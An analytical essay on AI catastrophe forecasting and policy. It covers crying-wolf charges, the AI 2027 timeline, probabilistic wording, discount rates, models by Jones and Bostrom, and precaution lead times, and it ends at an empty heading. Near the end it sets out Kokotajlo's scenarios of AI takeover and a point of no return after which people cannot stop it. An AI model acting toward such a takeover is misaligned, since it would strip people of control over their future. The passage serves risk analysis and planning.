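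People planning for the year-2000 problem also had the unusual advantage of knowing its date, and the argument was about how much damage it would do. Yudkowsky and Soares claim to know how severe an AI catastrophe would be, but not when it would happen.

### Have AI-risk advocates cried wolf?

The journalist Kevin Roose, chairing a panel at a *New York Times* conference in late 2024, said that AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". An investor on the same panel said that people had also expected trains and electricity to end the world.

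The broader charge, that people also predicted earlier technologies would end humanity, is weak. Victorian doctors worried that the motion of trains drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared, with good reason, that overhead wires would electrocute them. But one AI safety advocate searched for serious predictions that trains or electricity would wipe out humanity and found none.

The same advocate asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already failed, and received none that qualified. This is thin evidence, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them were sympathetic to AI safety. Stronger evidence is that critics who made the accusation in public rarely quoted a failed prediction. They tended to cite calls for regulation, such as the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which gave no date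 for a catastrophe.

Several well-known warners have given dates, but most of those dates are still in the future.

| Who | What they predicted | When the date passes |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 1999 | Nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and by default kill everyone | 2010 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2023 | AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years | 2028 to 2043 |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Superintelligence by the end of 2027, in a scenario | End of 2027 |
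| Greg Colbourn | Bet €10,000 on extinction by the end of 2027 | End of 2027 |

Yudkowsky's prediction failed. It concerned a different technology, he was about 20 when he made it, and he has since disowned what he wrote in that period. Still, a listener can reasonably consider it when deciding how much to trust his confidence now.

Some advocates have also set thresholds that, like dates, can pass without a disaster. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, proposed strict rules for models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 calculations, arguing that such models could threaten humanity's existence if seriously misaligned. Meta had already released a model above the lower limit for anyone to download, and no disaster followed. Proposing to regulate a possible danger is different from predicting that it will happen. But if advocates describe a model as a possible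 threat to humanity and it turns out to be an ordinary chatbot, the public will reasonably take the next such warning less seriously.

The charge of crying wolf is mostly wrong about dated predictions of AI catastrophe, but partly right about the general tone. The reply that no credible date has passed will also weaken with time. The advocate who searched for failed predictions conceded that it will be fair to say the movement cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared within ten years.

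### How a scenario became a forecast

*AI 2027* is the clearest case of warners losing credibility over a named date, and they lost it before the date arrived. The title gave their most likely year, not their median. One co-author later explained that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but by the time he moved it to 2028, the draft was nearly finished and changing every date would have been a lot of work.

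When the authors published later dates at the turn of 2026, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described them as "backpedaling". Its subheading said a leading doomsayer was rethinking the timeline for "Humanity's End", although the article noted that the update didn't predict whether or when AI would destroy humanity. The forecast was about when AI could write code and do research by itself. The article also reported Kokotajlo's explanation that 2027 had never been a certainty, but a reader who saw only the subheading would have thought he had postponed a prediction of the end of humanity.

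After the dates had moved, some readers also questioned the title. In an online discussion, one argued that the authors should have chosen a year between 2028 and 2030, because once 2027 passed the public would dismiss them as people who are always wrong. Another replied that it can be right to warn people about an early date even if it is less than 50 percent likely. Both have a point. A government should know about a 30 percent chance of superintelligence within three years, but it can't learn that probability from a year in a title.

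How much trust should the authors lose if 2027 ends without superintelligence? Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that they understand AI progress and that they don't, and that in the second case nothing will happen by the end of 2027. If the authors gave the event a probability of p, Bayes' rule puts the reader's trust after a quiet 2027 at

(1 − p) / (2 − p)

If they had said 90 percent, trust should fall from 50 percent to 9 percent. If they had said 50 percent, it should fall to 33 percent, and if they had said 20 percent, to 44 percent. A reader who mistakes a most likely year for a near-certainty will lose far more trust in the authors than their actual forecast warrants.

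### Did claims of imminence do harm?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants society to work much harder on AI safety, and says that even 10 to 20 years is not a lot of time. But in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that people who said AGI was close gave AI companies free publicity and made them rich. He says they also convinced governments that the technology was vital to national survival, so governments rushed to use unreliable systems in war. He also worries that nobody will listen when real AGI arrives.

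Warnings plausibly added to the excitement, but Marcus doesn't show how much. The companies also advertised themselves heavily. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, boasted that using GPT-5 felt like talking to an expert with a doctorate in every subject. Investors and generals would have heard such claims even if no safety researcher had mentioned a date.

The shorter forecasts of late 2026 count against part of Marcus's case. In the summer of 2025 he wrote that timelines of two to three years didn't "pass the sniff test", and that he saw no evidence of AI outcompeting human scientists except in menial work. By September 2026 AI had solved a famous open problem in mathematics, and by November the *AI 2027* team thought AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027. But his complaint about the effects of talk of short timelines doesn't depend on whether the dates are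 right. A true statement that AGI is two years away might start a race as easily as a false one, perhaps more easily.

A post on LessWrong raised a different worry, that the AI-risk community had spent about two decades trying to frighten people into action. It proposed that if 2028 arrives uneventfully, the community should stop and reconsider the alarm. A commenter gave the analogy of a group that in 2025 expects most new cars to drive themselves by 2027, and in 2028 expects it by 2030. After enough postponements, the commenter argued, one should suspect the method. But the commenter added that the delay to *AI 2027* was only one postponement, and that forecasts of AGI had mostly moved closer over the years.

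Agreeing on a check in advance is a good idea because it stops people from inventing excuses afterwards. 2028 is a better time for the check because the November forecasts give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually everything before then. Under the same assumptions as before, if 2028 arrives uneventfully, a reader's trust in those forecasters should fall from 50 percent to between 26 and 39 percent. That is enough to reconsider how they make forecasts, but it would be almost no evidence about whether superintelligent AI would be dangerous once built. The check also needs a definition of "uneventful", because people could disagree about whether the word covers a year in which AI replaced millions of workers but killed nobody.

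Many prominent researchers never thought their case depended on an early date. In late 2025, after GPT-5 had disappointed many users, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan said that the idea of imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong". *MIT Technology Review* then published interviews from conversations with 20 people who work on AI safety and governance. According to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which reprints the article's opening, most of them now expected dangerous AI slightly later than they had a year before, and none of this had changed their minds about the danger. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that the concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that AGI at any time in the next 30 years would be reason enough for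 many people to work on it.

Krishnan's verdict was premature, because one disappointing product couldn't settle a question about the next several years. A year later, forecast timelines were shorter than they had been before the disappointment. The relief of researchers like Jeffrey Ladish, who had said "Thank God we have more time," was also premature. Russell's position, that a late date doesn't make AI safe, has held up best. By the same reasoning, the new forecasts of an earlier date shouldn't be treated as evidence that AI is dangerous.

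Even so, people who say the date doesn't matter to their case may lose the public's attention when it passes without a catastrophe. One researcher warned in 2023 that if dangerous AI was more than ten years away, that year's alarm would look silly by 2028, as the world was entering the period of greatest risk. Others answered that AI would keep doing impressive things in the meantime, so few people would think the worry had been foolish. So far the second view looks closer to the truth.

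### How to give a date without overclaiming

A forecaster who wants to be honest has to fit a whole probability distribution into a sentence. A forecaster might, for example, see a 10 percent chance of transformative AI before 2028, 25 percent before 2030, 50 percent before 2034, 75 percent before 2045 and 90 percent before 2070. All the statements in this table describe that forecast.

| Statement | What it does well | What it gives up |
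|---|---|---|
| "2034" | Easy to remember and repeat | Hides a one-in-four chance before 2030, and looks wrong in 2035 |
| "Probably between 2028 and 2070" | Has an 80 percent chance of being right | Too wide for most plans, and sounds like a shrug |
| "25 percent before 2030, 50 percent before 2034, 75 percent before 2045" | Shows both the early risk and the long tail | Three numbers to remember, and headlines will keep only one |
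| "We can't rule it out before 2030" | Warns of early arrival without promising it | Would be just as true if the chance were 2 percent, and no outcome can prove it wrong |

The three-number version gives the quartiles, the dates that divide the forecast into four equally likely parts. American universities publish the middle range of their students' test scores in a similar way, and applicants seem to understand it. But a person who had tried to explain AI timelines to friends thought three numbers would confuse most of them, and had found that people considered even "between 2030 and 2040" unhelpfully vague. As a compromise, Toby Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule it out before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. This is short and gives two dates, but the listener still can't tell how large the early risk is.

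Experiments suggest that it helps to include the probability in a warning. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, had students play 100 rounds of a game for money. In one version, they could pay 75 tokens for safety in each round or risk losing 100. Some students saw the probability of the loss, while others saw only advice to pay or to take the risk. When the danger was high enough to justify paying, students who saw the probability paid 88 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for those who saw only the advice. False alarms made both groups less willing to act on later alarms, especially the group that saw only advice. Explaining how the advice was worked out did little to make up for leaving out the probability.

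LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, found something similar when participants had to decide whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference, but adding a probability to the forecast made people follow the advice more often and decide better.

Some campaigners argue that a person who believes doom is 90 percent likely should say so, and they are right, since 90 percent is also a probability. They also argue that hedged language never produces urgent political action. The experiments count against this, because students responded more to a number than to a flat instruction. But the students played 100 rounds and could learn from experience how far to trust the numbers. Nobody can learn that way how far to trust a 25 percent chance of transformative AI before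 2030, so giving a number may help less with AI.

Bolton and Katok also tested advice and probability together, which worked nearly as well in each situation as whichever worked better alone. The forecaster in the table could say, "There is about a one-in-four chance before 2030 and an even chance before 2034, so governments should start preparing now." This leaves out the long tail after 2045, which matters to anyone planning a career or an endowment. But it gives the probability of the early date, and if the event hasn't happened by 2030, listeners can see that the forecaster had thought this the likelier outcome.

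## How much less does a catastrophe count if it is further away?

Someone who hears a forecast of "one in four before 2030 and an even chance before 2034" still has to decide how much to give up now to prevent the catastrophe. Economists usually give less weight to later losses. They reduce a loss by a fixed percentage, the discount rate, for each year of delay, and call the result its present value.

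At 3 percent a year, £23 invested today grows to about £100 in 50 years. A government that uses this rate should therefore pay at most £23 now to prevent a certain loss of £100 in 50 years. In general, a loss of £100 in t years has a present value of £100/(1 + r)^t, where r is the annual discount rate.

| Discount rate | Loss of 100 in 5 years | In 50 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 91 | 37 | 14 |
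| 3 percent | 86 | 23 | 5 |
| 7 percent | 71 | 3.4 | 0.1 |

Discounting at 7 percent a year instead of 3 percent makes little difference to the weight of a loss in five years, but it divides the weight of a loss in a century by about 45.

Governments use rates across this range. Under rules from 2003, American agencies use both 3 percent, for effects on people's consumption, and 7 percent, for effects on investment. The Biden administration replaced both with 2 percent in 2023, but President Trump restored the old rules by executive order in early 2025 (EDGI, *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*). Britain cut its main rate from 3.5 to 3 percent in its autumn 2026 Budget (University of York, 2026).

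### Two certain catastrophes with different weights

The table assumes that the date is known. Someone who knows only the hazard rate has to average over all possible dates. With a constant hazard h, the chance that the event has not happened by year t is e^(−ht), so the chance that it happens in a short stretch dt around that year is h·e^(−ht)·dt. Discounting multiplies a loss in year t by e^(−rt). Adding up every possible date gives

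∫₀^∞ h·e^(−ht)·e^(−rt) dt = h/(h + r)

This is the share of the loss that counts today.

| Hazard per year | Average wait | Share at r = 1% | Share at r = 3% | Share at r = 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10 years | 91% | 77% | 59% |
| 1 percent | 100 years | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 0.1 percent | 1,000 years | 9% | 3% | 1% |

All three events are certain to happen eventually, but at a discount rate of 3 percent, a government should pay three times as much to remove the first danger as the second, and about 24 times as much as the third. It can't work out which of these sums to pay from an occurrence claim alone.

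Uncertainty about the date can also make a loss count for more. At a 3 percent discount rate, a loss that is certain to occur in 100 years has a present value of 5 percent of its size. If the wait is 100 years only on average, with a constant hazard, the present value is 25 percent, because the possibility of an earlier date raises it more than the possibility of a later date lowers it. Someone who thinks a loss is "probably a century off" and discounts it by exactly 100 years can therefore underestimate its present value fivefold.

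### What goes into a discount rate

The British Treasury has built its rate from a version of the formula that Chow and colleagues used for interest rates. It is named after the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + μg + L

- δ is pure impatience, which means giving less weight to a person's welfare just because it comes later.
- μg is the effect of growing wealth. If people become richer at a rate g, an extra pound will matter less to them, and μ measures how quickly it loses importance.
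- L allows for the chance that a catastrophe will prevent anyone from enjoying the benefit.

The old British figures were 0.5 percent for δ, 1 for μ, 2 percent for g and 1 percent for L, which add up to 3.5 percent. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), the independent review behind the recent cut, recommended lowering g to 1.5 percent and raising μ to 1.25. Freeman and Groom subtracted half a percentage point because the possibility of an economic disaster is a reason to save more. This gave 1.875 percent, which they rounded to 2 percent after comparing it with bond yields, foreign practice and a survey. They then added 1 percentage point because most public projects pay off best when the economy is already doing well.

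### Is it wrong to care less about later people?

Ramsey rejected the first term. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), he called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination.

In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit argue against counting harms less merely because they happen later. They ask the reader to imagine dying of cancer at 21 because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. Discounting for time alone could justify her choice. At 1 percent a year, one death in her time would outweigh more than 700 million deaths today.

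Cowen and Parfit accept that there are often good reasons to give less weight to a later effect. It may be less likely to happen, or the people it affects may be richer. But these reasons don't grow at a fixed percentage each year, and sometimes they don't apply at all. If radioactive waste will be just as dangerous in 300 years as it is today, the harm it does then should count in full. Cowen and Parfit want policymakers to state each reason separately, because a single discount rate doesn't show which reasons apply.

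The economist Kenneth Arrow defended some impatience because having none would require people to save too much. If investment earns a steady return forever and δ is zero, the Ramsey formula implies that people should save a share 1/μ of their income, which is 80 percent when μ is 1.25. Hardly anyone thinks we have a duty to live on a fifth of our income to enrich descendants who will already be richer than we are. Arrow concluded that people may reasonably favour themselves and those close to them over strangers in the distant future.

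Cowen and Parfit reply that this shows only that there is a limit to what a generation must sacrifice. A parent may save their own child before two strangers without believing that the strangers' lives are worth less. Their reply seems ethically right to me, but it doesn't give governments a value for δ. Freeman and Groom kept δ at 0.5 percent, based partly on expert opinion. They also recommended reporting the undiscounted benefits of projects that affect later generations, so that people can discuss fairness separately.

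### How Stern and Nordhaus disagreed

The best-known dispute over these terms concerned climate change. In a 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern set δ at 0.1 percent, μ at 1 and growth at about 1.3 percent, for a discount rate of 1.4 percent. The climate economist William Nordhaus used 1.5 percent for δ, 2 for μ and about 2 percent for growth, for a rate of 5.5 percent. A loss of 100 a century from now is worth about 25 today at Stern's rate and 0.5 at Nordhaus's. Stern called for large, immediate cuts in emissions, while Nordhaus favoured a carbon tax that started low and rose. When Nordhaus put Stern's discounting assumptions into his own model, the best tax was roughly ten times higher, so most of the disagreement came from the discount rate rather than climate science.

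Nordhaus argued that the discount rate should match what investments earn. If other investments earn 5.5 percent, a government that puts money into a climate project earning 2 percent leaves its descendants poorer than if it had chosen those investments. Stern answered that market rates reflect how living people plan their own lives, and that people who don't exist yet can't take part in the market.

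Nordhaus's argument is strong for losses that money can make up for, but much weaker for extinction, because an investment fund can't compensate people who are dead or were never born.

Stern's 0.1 percent stood for the yearly chance that humanity would go extinct, not for impatience. That rate implies nearly a 10 percent risk of extinction over a century.

### Why the rate should fall with distance

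Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, showed in 1998 that uncertainty about the right discount rate is a reason to use lower rates for more distant years. Suppose the correct rate is equally likely to be 1 or 7 percent. A loss of 100 in a century has a present value of 37 at 1 percent and 0.1 at 7 percent. The average of those values is 18.5, which equals discounting at 1.7 percent a year. Discounting at the average rate, 4 percent, would give a present value of only 2.

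| Years ahead | Average present value of a loss of 100 | Single rate that gives the same value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 3.9% |
| 10 | 71 | 3.5% |
| 50 | 32 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 18.5 | 1.7% |

After a century, the possibility that the rate is 7 percent contributes almost nothing, so the low rate decides the result.

Britain adopted falling discount rates in 2003. Freeman and Groom still support them, but found that the ups and downs of British consumption since 1830 justify little decline. Most of the decline comes from the possibility that growth will settle at a permanently lower level. They recommended 3 percent for the first 30 years, 2.5 percent for years 31 to 75 and 2.25 percent up to year 125. Under that schedule, a loss of 100 in a century counts for about 8 instead of 5. Beyond year 125, they would drop standard rates and analyse people's welfare directly, because tiny changes in the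 assumptions have huge effects.

### Why the growth term fits extinction badly

The growth term rests on the idea that a pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. But extinction takes lives rather than money, and people generally pay more to avoid death as they get richer. For this reason, British guidance has long used a rate of only 1.5 percent for health. Freeman and Groom would instead convert health into money, let its value rise each year, and discount it like everything else. If the value rises by 2 percent a year, 100 deaths 50 years from now count as about 61 deaths today at the 3 percent rate, compared with 23 without the adjustment.

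With AI the mistake could be extreme. If AI raised growth to 30 percent a year, a δ of 0.5 percent and a μ of 1.25 would give a discount rate of 38 percent. The deaths of everyone on Earth ten years later would then count 4 percent as much as the same deaths today, only because the victims would have been richer.

The growth term also assumes that growth continues, whereas a precaution against catastrophe is most valuable in futures where things go badly. Freeman and Groom recommend a rate of 1.5 percent for projects that act as insurance for society, such as pandemic preparedness. At that rate, which is reduced for later years, a loss of 100 a century from now counts as a loss of 34 today. But their examples are disasters that leave survivors, and they don't think any standard rate suits projects that could transform the whole economy.

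The catastrophe term can cause double counting. Suppose a government is deciding whether to pay for AI safety, and its discount rate includes 1 percent a year for the chance that AI kills everyone. It would then give less weight to preventing the catastrophe because the catastrophe might happen. Only dangers that the safety work wouldn't prevent belong in the catastrophe term.

### Does the date matter to someone with no impatience?

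A person who gives every life equal weight, whenever it is lived, still has reasons to care about the date of a catastrophe. One reason is that something else may end humanity first. If all other dangers together have a 0.1 percent chance of doing so each year, there is a 95 percent chance that people will be around to suffer an AI catastrophe in 50 years, and a 61 percent chance in 500. The person should therefore discount future harm at 0.1 percent a year, as Stern did.

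People in the future may also know more. Only people alive now can deal with a danger in 2030, but a danger in 2100 leaves time for researchers with better tools to deal with it. How long it is safe to wait depends on how long the precautions take to put in place.

The date also affects how much life comes before the end. If the annual hazard of extinction is 10 percent, humanity can expect ten more years, compared with a hundred if it is 1 percent. Those ninety years are a tiny part of the loss to someone who hopes humanity will last a million years, but they are most of what people alive today could lose, because many of them will die of something else first. For a person with a 2.5 percent chance of ordinary death each year, the chance that extinction kills them is h/(h + 0.025), where h is the annual hazard of extinction. That is 80 percent for the higher hazard and 29 percent for the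 lower. Ordinary mortality therefore acts like a 2.5 percent annual discount rate on their own stake, however patient they are.

### How much should we spend against AI's existential risk?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates the value of reducing that risk without counting future generations. He starts from the roughly $10 million that American agencies use as the value of preventing one death. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

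That is what complete safety would be worth, but spending may not achieve it. In Jones's main case, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and the danger comes all at once in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it, lowering it from 1 to 0.75 percent. Jones discounts by about 1 percent a year and assumes that people value extra consumption less as they get richer, with μ equal to 2.

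The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which leaves a risk of 0.67 percent. The best level of spending falls to 8.3 percent of GDP if the initial risk is half as large, and rises to 29.5 percent if people also care about one future generation the size of the present one.

Jones also varied the date. The last column of this table uses a 7 percent discount rate in the same equation, with everything else unchanged.

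| Danger arrives in | Best yearly spending at about 1 percent (Jones) | At 7 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 16.9% of GDP | 11.9% |
| 10 years | 15.8% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 10.2% | 3.0% |

At Jones's discount rate, a later danger justifies spending less each year but more in total, because the extra time lets people buy more safety. Spending 16.9 percent of GDP a year for 5 years comes to 0.85 of a year's GDP, while spending 10.2 percent a year for 20 years comes to about two years' GDP. At a 7 percent discount rate, the total is about 0.6 of a year's GDP whether the danger is 5 or 20 years away, because the heavier discounting cancels the benefit of the extra time.

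The weakest assumption is how much the spending reduces the risk, because nobody has measured it. If spending were only a fifth as effective as assumed, the best amount in the main case would be zero. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, including risks between 0 and 2 percent. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. I would not take 15.8 percent literally, because it is hard to see how AI safety research could absorb trillions of dollars a year. In a slide presentation, Jones suggests a more modest $100 billion a year, about a third of 1 percent of American GDP. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more to guard against catastrophes, without appealing to the distant future.

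In an earlier model, Jones calculated what risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year. The acceptable risk was 33 percent with μ at 1, but 2 percent or less with μ at 2 or 3, because at those values richer people gain little from more consumption. If AI also halved death rates, the acceptable risk was about 25 percent even with the higher μ. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, found that the case for accepting high risks weakens if the economy can also grow without advanced AI.

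### When should people now alive want superintelligence?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has spent much of his career arguing that extinction would be terrible because of the future lives it would prevent. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he leaves those lives out and asks which launch date would be best for people already alive.

Bostrom compares them to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease eventually will. The patient can wait for a better surgeon, but each month of waiting carries a risk of death. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette because people who refuse to play roulette are safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

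Suppose people have 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence that goes well would cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year. The average life would then last another 1,400 years. If launching now has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97 percent. The threshold depends heavily on those 1,400 years. If the AI added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33 percent.

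Discounting lowers it too. At 3 percent a year, 40 years of expected life are worth about 18 years today and 1,400 are worth about 33, so the break-even risk drops from 97 to 44 percent. A high discount rate normally makes people care less about a distant catastrophe. Here it makes them more cautious, because the deaths would come at launch and most of the benefit would come centuries later. (Bostrom notes that the effect can reverse if life after the launch is also much better, since impatient people want to reach it sooner.)

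Waiting helps if safety research keeps reducing the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of ordinary death now, m₁ the risk after a successful launch, and a the rate at which the danger of launching falls. Bostrom's model launches once that danger is down to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + a)

At that point, another year of ordinary deaths would take away as much expected life as another year of research would save. Without discounting, the formula gives these waits.

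| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 5% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | launch now | launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50 percent | launch now | 9 years | 9 years | 4 years |
| 95 percent | 31 years | 21 years | 15 years | 5 years |

Slow progress can favour an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress can favour one because the work is soon done. In the middle of the table, where a 50 percent risk falls by 5 percent a year, discounting at 3 percent lengthens the wait from 9 to 15 years.

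More detailed versions assume that researchers learn fastest once they can study the finished system. In these versions, it is often best to reach that stage quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using the system widely. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

When the risk falls by 5 percent a year, the best launch date in Bostrom's model carries a 32 percent chance of killing everyone. Few people would accept that, and in *Full speed ahead!* the mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is because the model leaves out most of what they value. He objects that it ignores future generations, although many living people care about them, and that it counts years of good life rather than what people say they want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for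 the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom also says nothing about consent, while Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble.

The first omission changes the answer most. Bostrom cites a simple model by Binder (2021) that counts only humanity's survival, not individual deaths, so the only drawback of waiting is that some other catastrophe might end humanity first. If the chance of that is 0.1 percent a year, and the risk from AI starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best wait is about 64 years instead of 9, and the risk at launch is about 2 percent instead of 32.

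Another critic pointed out that the simple model doesn't distinguish between a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and a certainty that 97 percent of people die while the rest live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, though it would at least leave survivors who could rebuild. Others complained that the model includes no outcome worse than death, such as a small group using an obedient AI to dominate everyone else forever.

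Bostrom replied that the 97 percent figure shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. He thinks the focus on existing people is only one part of a sensible moral view, but worth studying by itself. He had examined the interests of future generations in earlier papers, and he argued that governments usually care even less about distant generations than critics suppose. The paper also says it doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and lists many ways an attempted pause could backfire.

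These replies are a fair defence of the exercise, but they don't justify using the surgery comparison to decide what society should do, because a patient chooses for themselves and their death doesn't prevent anyone else from ever being born. Häggström worries that policymakers will remember the comparison and forget the limits. Bostrom is right, though, that delay has victims, and anyone who proposes waiting 64 years should admit that most people alive today would be dead by then.

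Medical progress could greatly reduce that conflict. If treatments developed without superintelligence cut ordinary death rates by 90 percent, Bostrom's formula would give a wait of about 53 years instead of 9, even for people who cared only about themselves.

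## When must preparation start if nobody knows the date?

The latest safe time to start preparing is the date of the danger minus the lead time, which is how long a precaution takes from the decision to start until it works. A distant danger can therefore be more urgent than a near one. A town that expects a flood in ten years and needs ten years to build a sea wall must start today, while a town that expects a flood next month and needs an afternoon to stack sandbags can wait several weeks.

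Precautions against AI can take years to put in place. The European Union proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the first duties for developers of general-purpose AI took effect in August 2025. At that pace, a law proposed today would begin to take effect in about April 2031.

### An asteroid due in 2069

The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about superintelligent AI to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), replies that when to worry depends on both when the problem will arrive and how long a solution will take. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, he asks, "would we wait until 2068 to start working on a solution?" He expects the world would start an emergency project at once, because nobody could say in advance how long it would take. He later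 made the same point by saying that the concern "isn't about imminence", a remark reprinted in Obsolete.

Uncertainty about the lead time is a reason to start earlier than the average lead time would require. Suppose the asteroid is 15 years away and a defence is equally likely to take 5 years or 15, an average of 10. A project that starts in 5 years, with 10 years left, has a 50 percent chance of finishing too late, while one that starts now will finish in time either way.

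Asteroids are an easier problem than AI in some respects. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path decades ahead, and they know that the solution is to push it. An early push can be gentler. Leaving aside the sun's gravity, changing an asteroid's speed by 2 centimetres a second moves it about 6,300 kilometres in ten years, roughly the radius of the Earth. To move it as far with one year left, the push must be ten times as strong. With AI, people disagree about whether a catastrophe is coming, and researchers don't know what would prevent one.

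Russell's argument is therefore a reply to people who dismiss the danger only because it is decades away. It doesn't show that the danger is real or that today's research will help. He also replies to Ng that companies are already spending heavily to build such AI. He thinks a closer comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there.

### Starting now or in three years

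Most precautions have to start without a known date. Suppose a precaution takes five years to complete, and a government can start it now or in three years. With a constant catastrophe hazard of h per year, the chance that the precaution is ready in time is e^(−5h) if the government starts now and e^(−8h) if it waits.

| Hazard per year | Average wait for the event | Ready in time, starting now | Ready in time, starting in three years | Cost of waiting |
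|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 100 years | 95% | 92% | 3 points |
| 10 percent | 10 years | 61% | 45% | 16 points |
| 16 percent | about 6 years | 45% | 28% | 17 points |
| 50 percent | 2 years | 8% | 2% | 6 points |

The delay matters only if the event comes between five and eight years from now. If it comes sooner, the precaution is too late either way, and if it comes later, the precaution is ready either way. The last column is the chance that the event falls within those three years. That chance is highest at a hazard of about 16 percent a year, when the average wait is a little over six years.

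So waiting does the most harm when the danger is about as many years away as the precaution takes to prepare. It also does harm when the danger is nearer or farther away. At a hazard of 50 percent, the chance of being ready in time is already small, and delay removes more than three quarters of it. At a hazard of 1 percent, delay lowers that chance by 3 percentage points, which is a lot if the precaution would save everyone.

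If the event is probably very near, the government needs a quicker precaution more than an earlier start on a slow one. Suppose the five-year precaution always works once it is ready, and an alternative takes one year but works only half the time. At a hazard of 50 percent a year, the quick one has a 30 percent chance of preventing the catastrophe and the slow one has an 8 percent chance. At 10 percent a year, the quick one has a 45 percent chance and the slow one has a 61 percent chance. The quick one is better whenever the hazard is above about 17 percent a year.

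Forecasts of AI rarely have a constant hazard. The forecaster imagined earlier gave transformative AI an even chance of arriving before 2034. If every year within each period of that forecast is equally likely, a three-year delay has these effects.

| Lead time | Ready before the AI, starting in January 2027 | Starting in January 2030 | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% | 69% | 21 points |
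| 5 years | 63% | 48% | 15 points |
| 15 years | 32% | 25% | 7 points |

The delay does the most harm to the one-year precaution, which would otherwise have been ready for all but the earliest dates. A government can safely leave quick precautions until last only if it will get a year's warning, and whether to rely on that warning is a separate question. The 15-year precaution has only a one-in-three chance of being ready even if work starts immediately. That chance of preventing a catastrophe may still make it worth having, but it is too risky to rely on alone.

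### Which date is the deadline?

These calculations treat the arrival of transformative AI as the deadline. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) that the deadline is the point of no return, when people can no longer do much to reduce the risk, and that this could come years before anyone deploys a superhuman AI.

In one of Kokotajlo's examples, developers have built a superhuman AI and kept it contained, but nobody knows how to make such systems safe. Others will soon build and release their own, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger. A takeover might take years, but people can no longer stop it. In another example, many weaker systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that politicians won't restrict them. In a third, AI is unimpressive at everything except persuasion, and people use it to make politics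 so tribal that no government can pay attention to the risk.

Only the first of these stories requires superhuman AI. In the others, people could pass the point of no return without noticing, while AI still seemed manageable. Kokotajlo quotes Toby Ord making a similar point about climate change, where the damage comes long after the emissions. Ord recommends focusing on "the time of action" instead of the time of the event.

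An earlier deadline has the same effect as a longer lead time. If the point of no return comes two years before transformative AI, the chance that the five-year precaution is ready in time falls from 63 to 50 percent, even if work starts in January 2027.

The point of no return could also come after the milestone that people forecast. If AI that matches top experts arrives in 2030, but its developers can still switch it off and retrain it until 2033, a precaution ready in 2032 is in time. Anyone who plans from an AI timeline has to add or subtract the gap between the two dates, and there is little evidence about how long it is or even which date comes first.

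There may not be a single deadline. Kokotajlo accepts that people might lose influence gradually over several years, and that this may already have begun. In that case, the same work becomes less effective with each year of delay. If the work lost a tenth of its effect every year, doing it three years from now would achieve about 73 percent as much as doing it today.

### When it pays to wait

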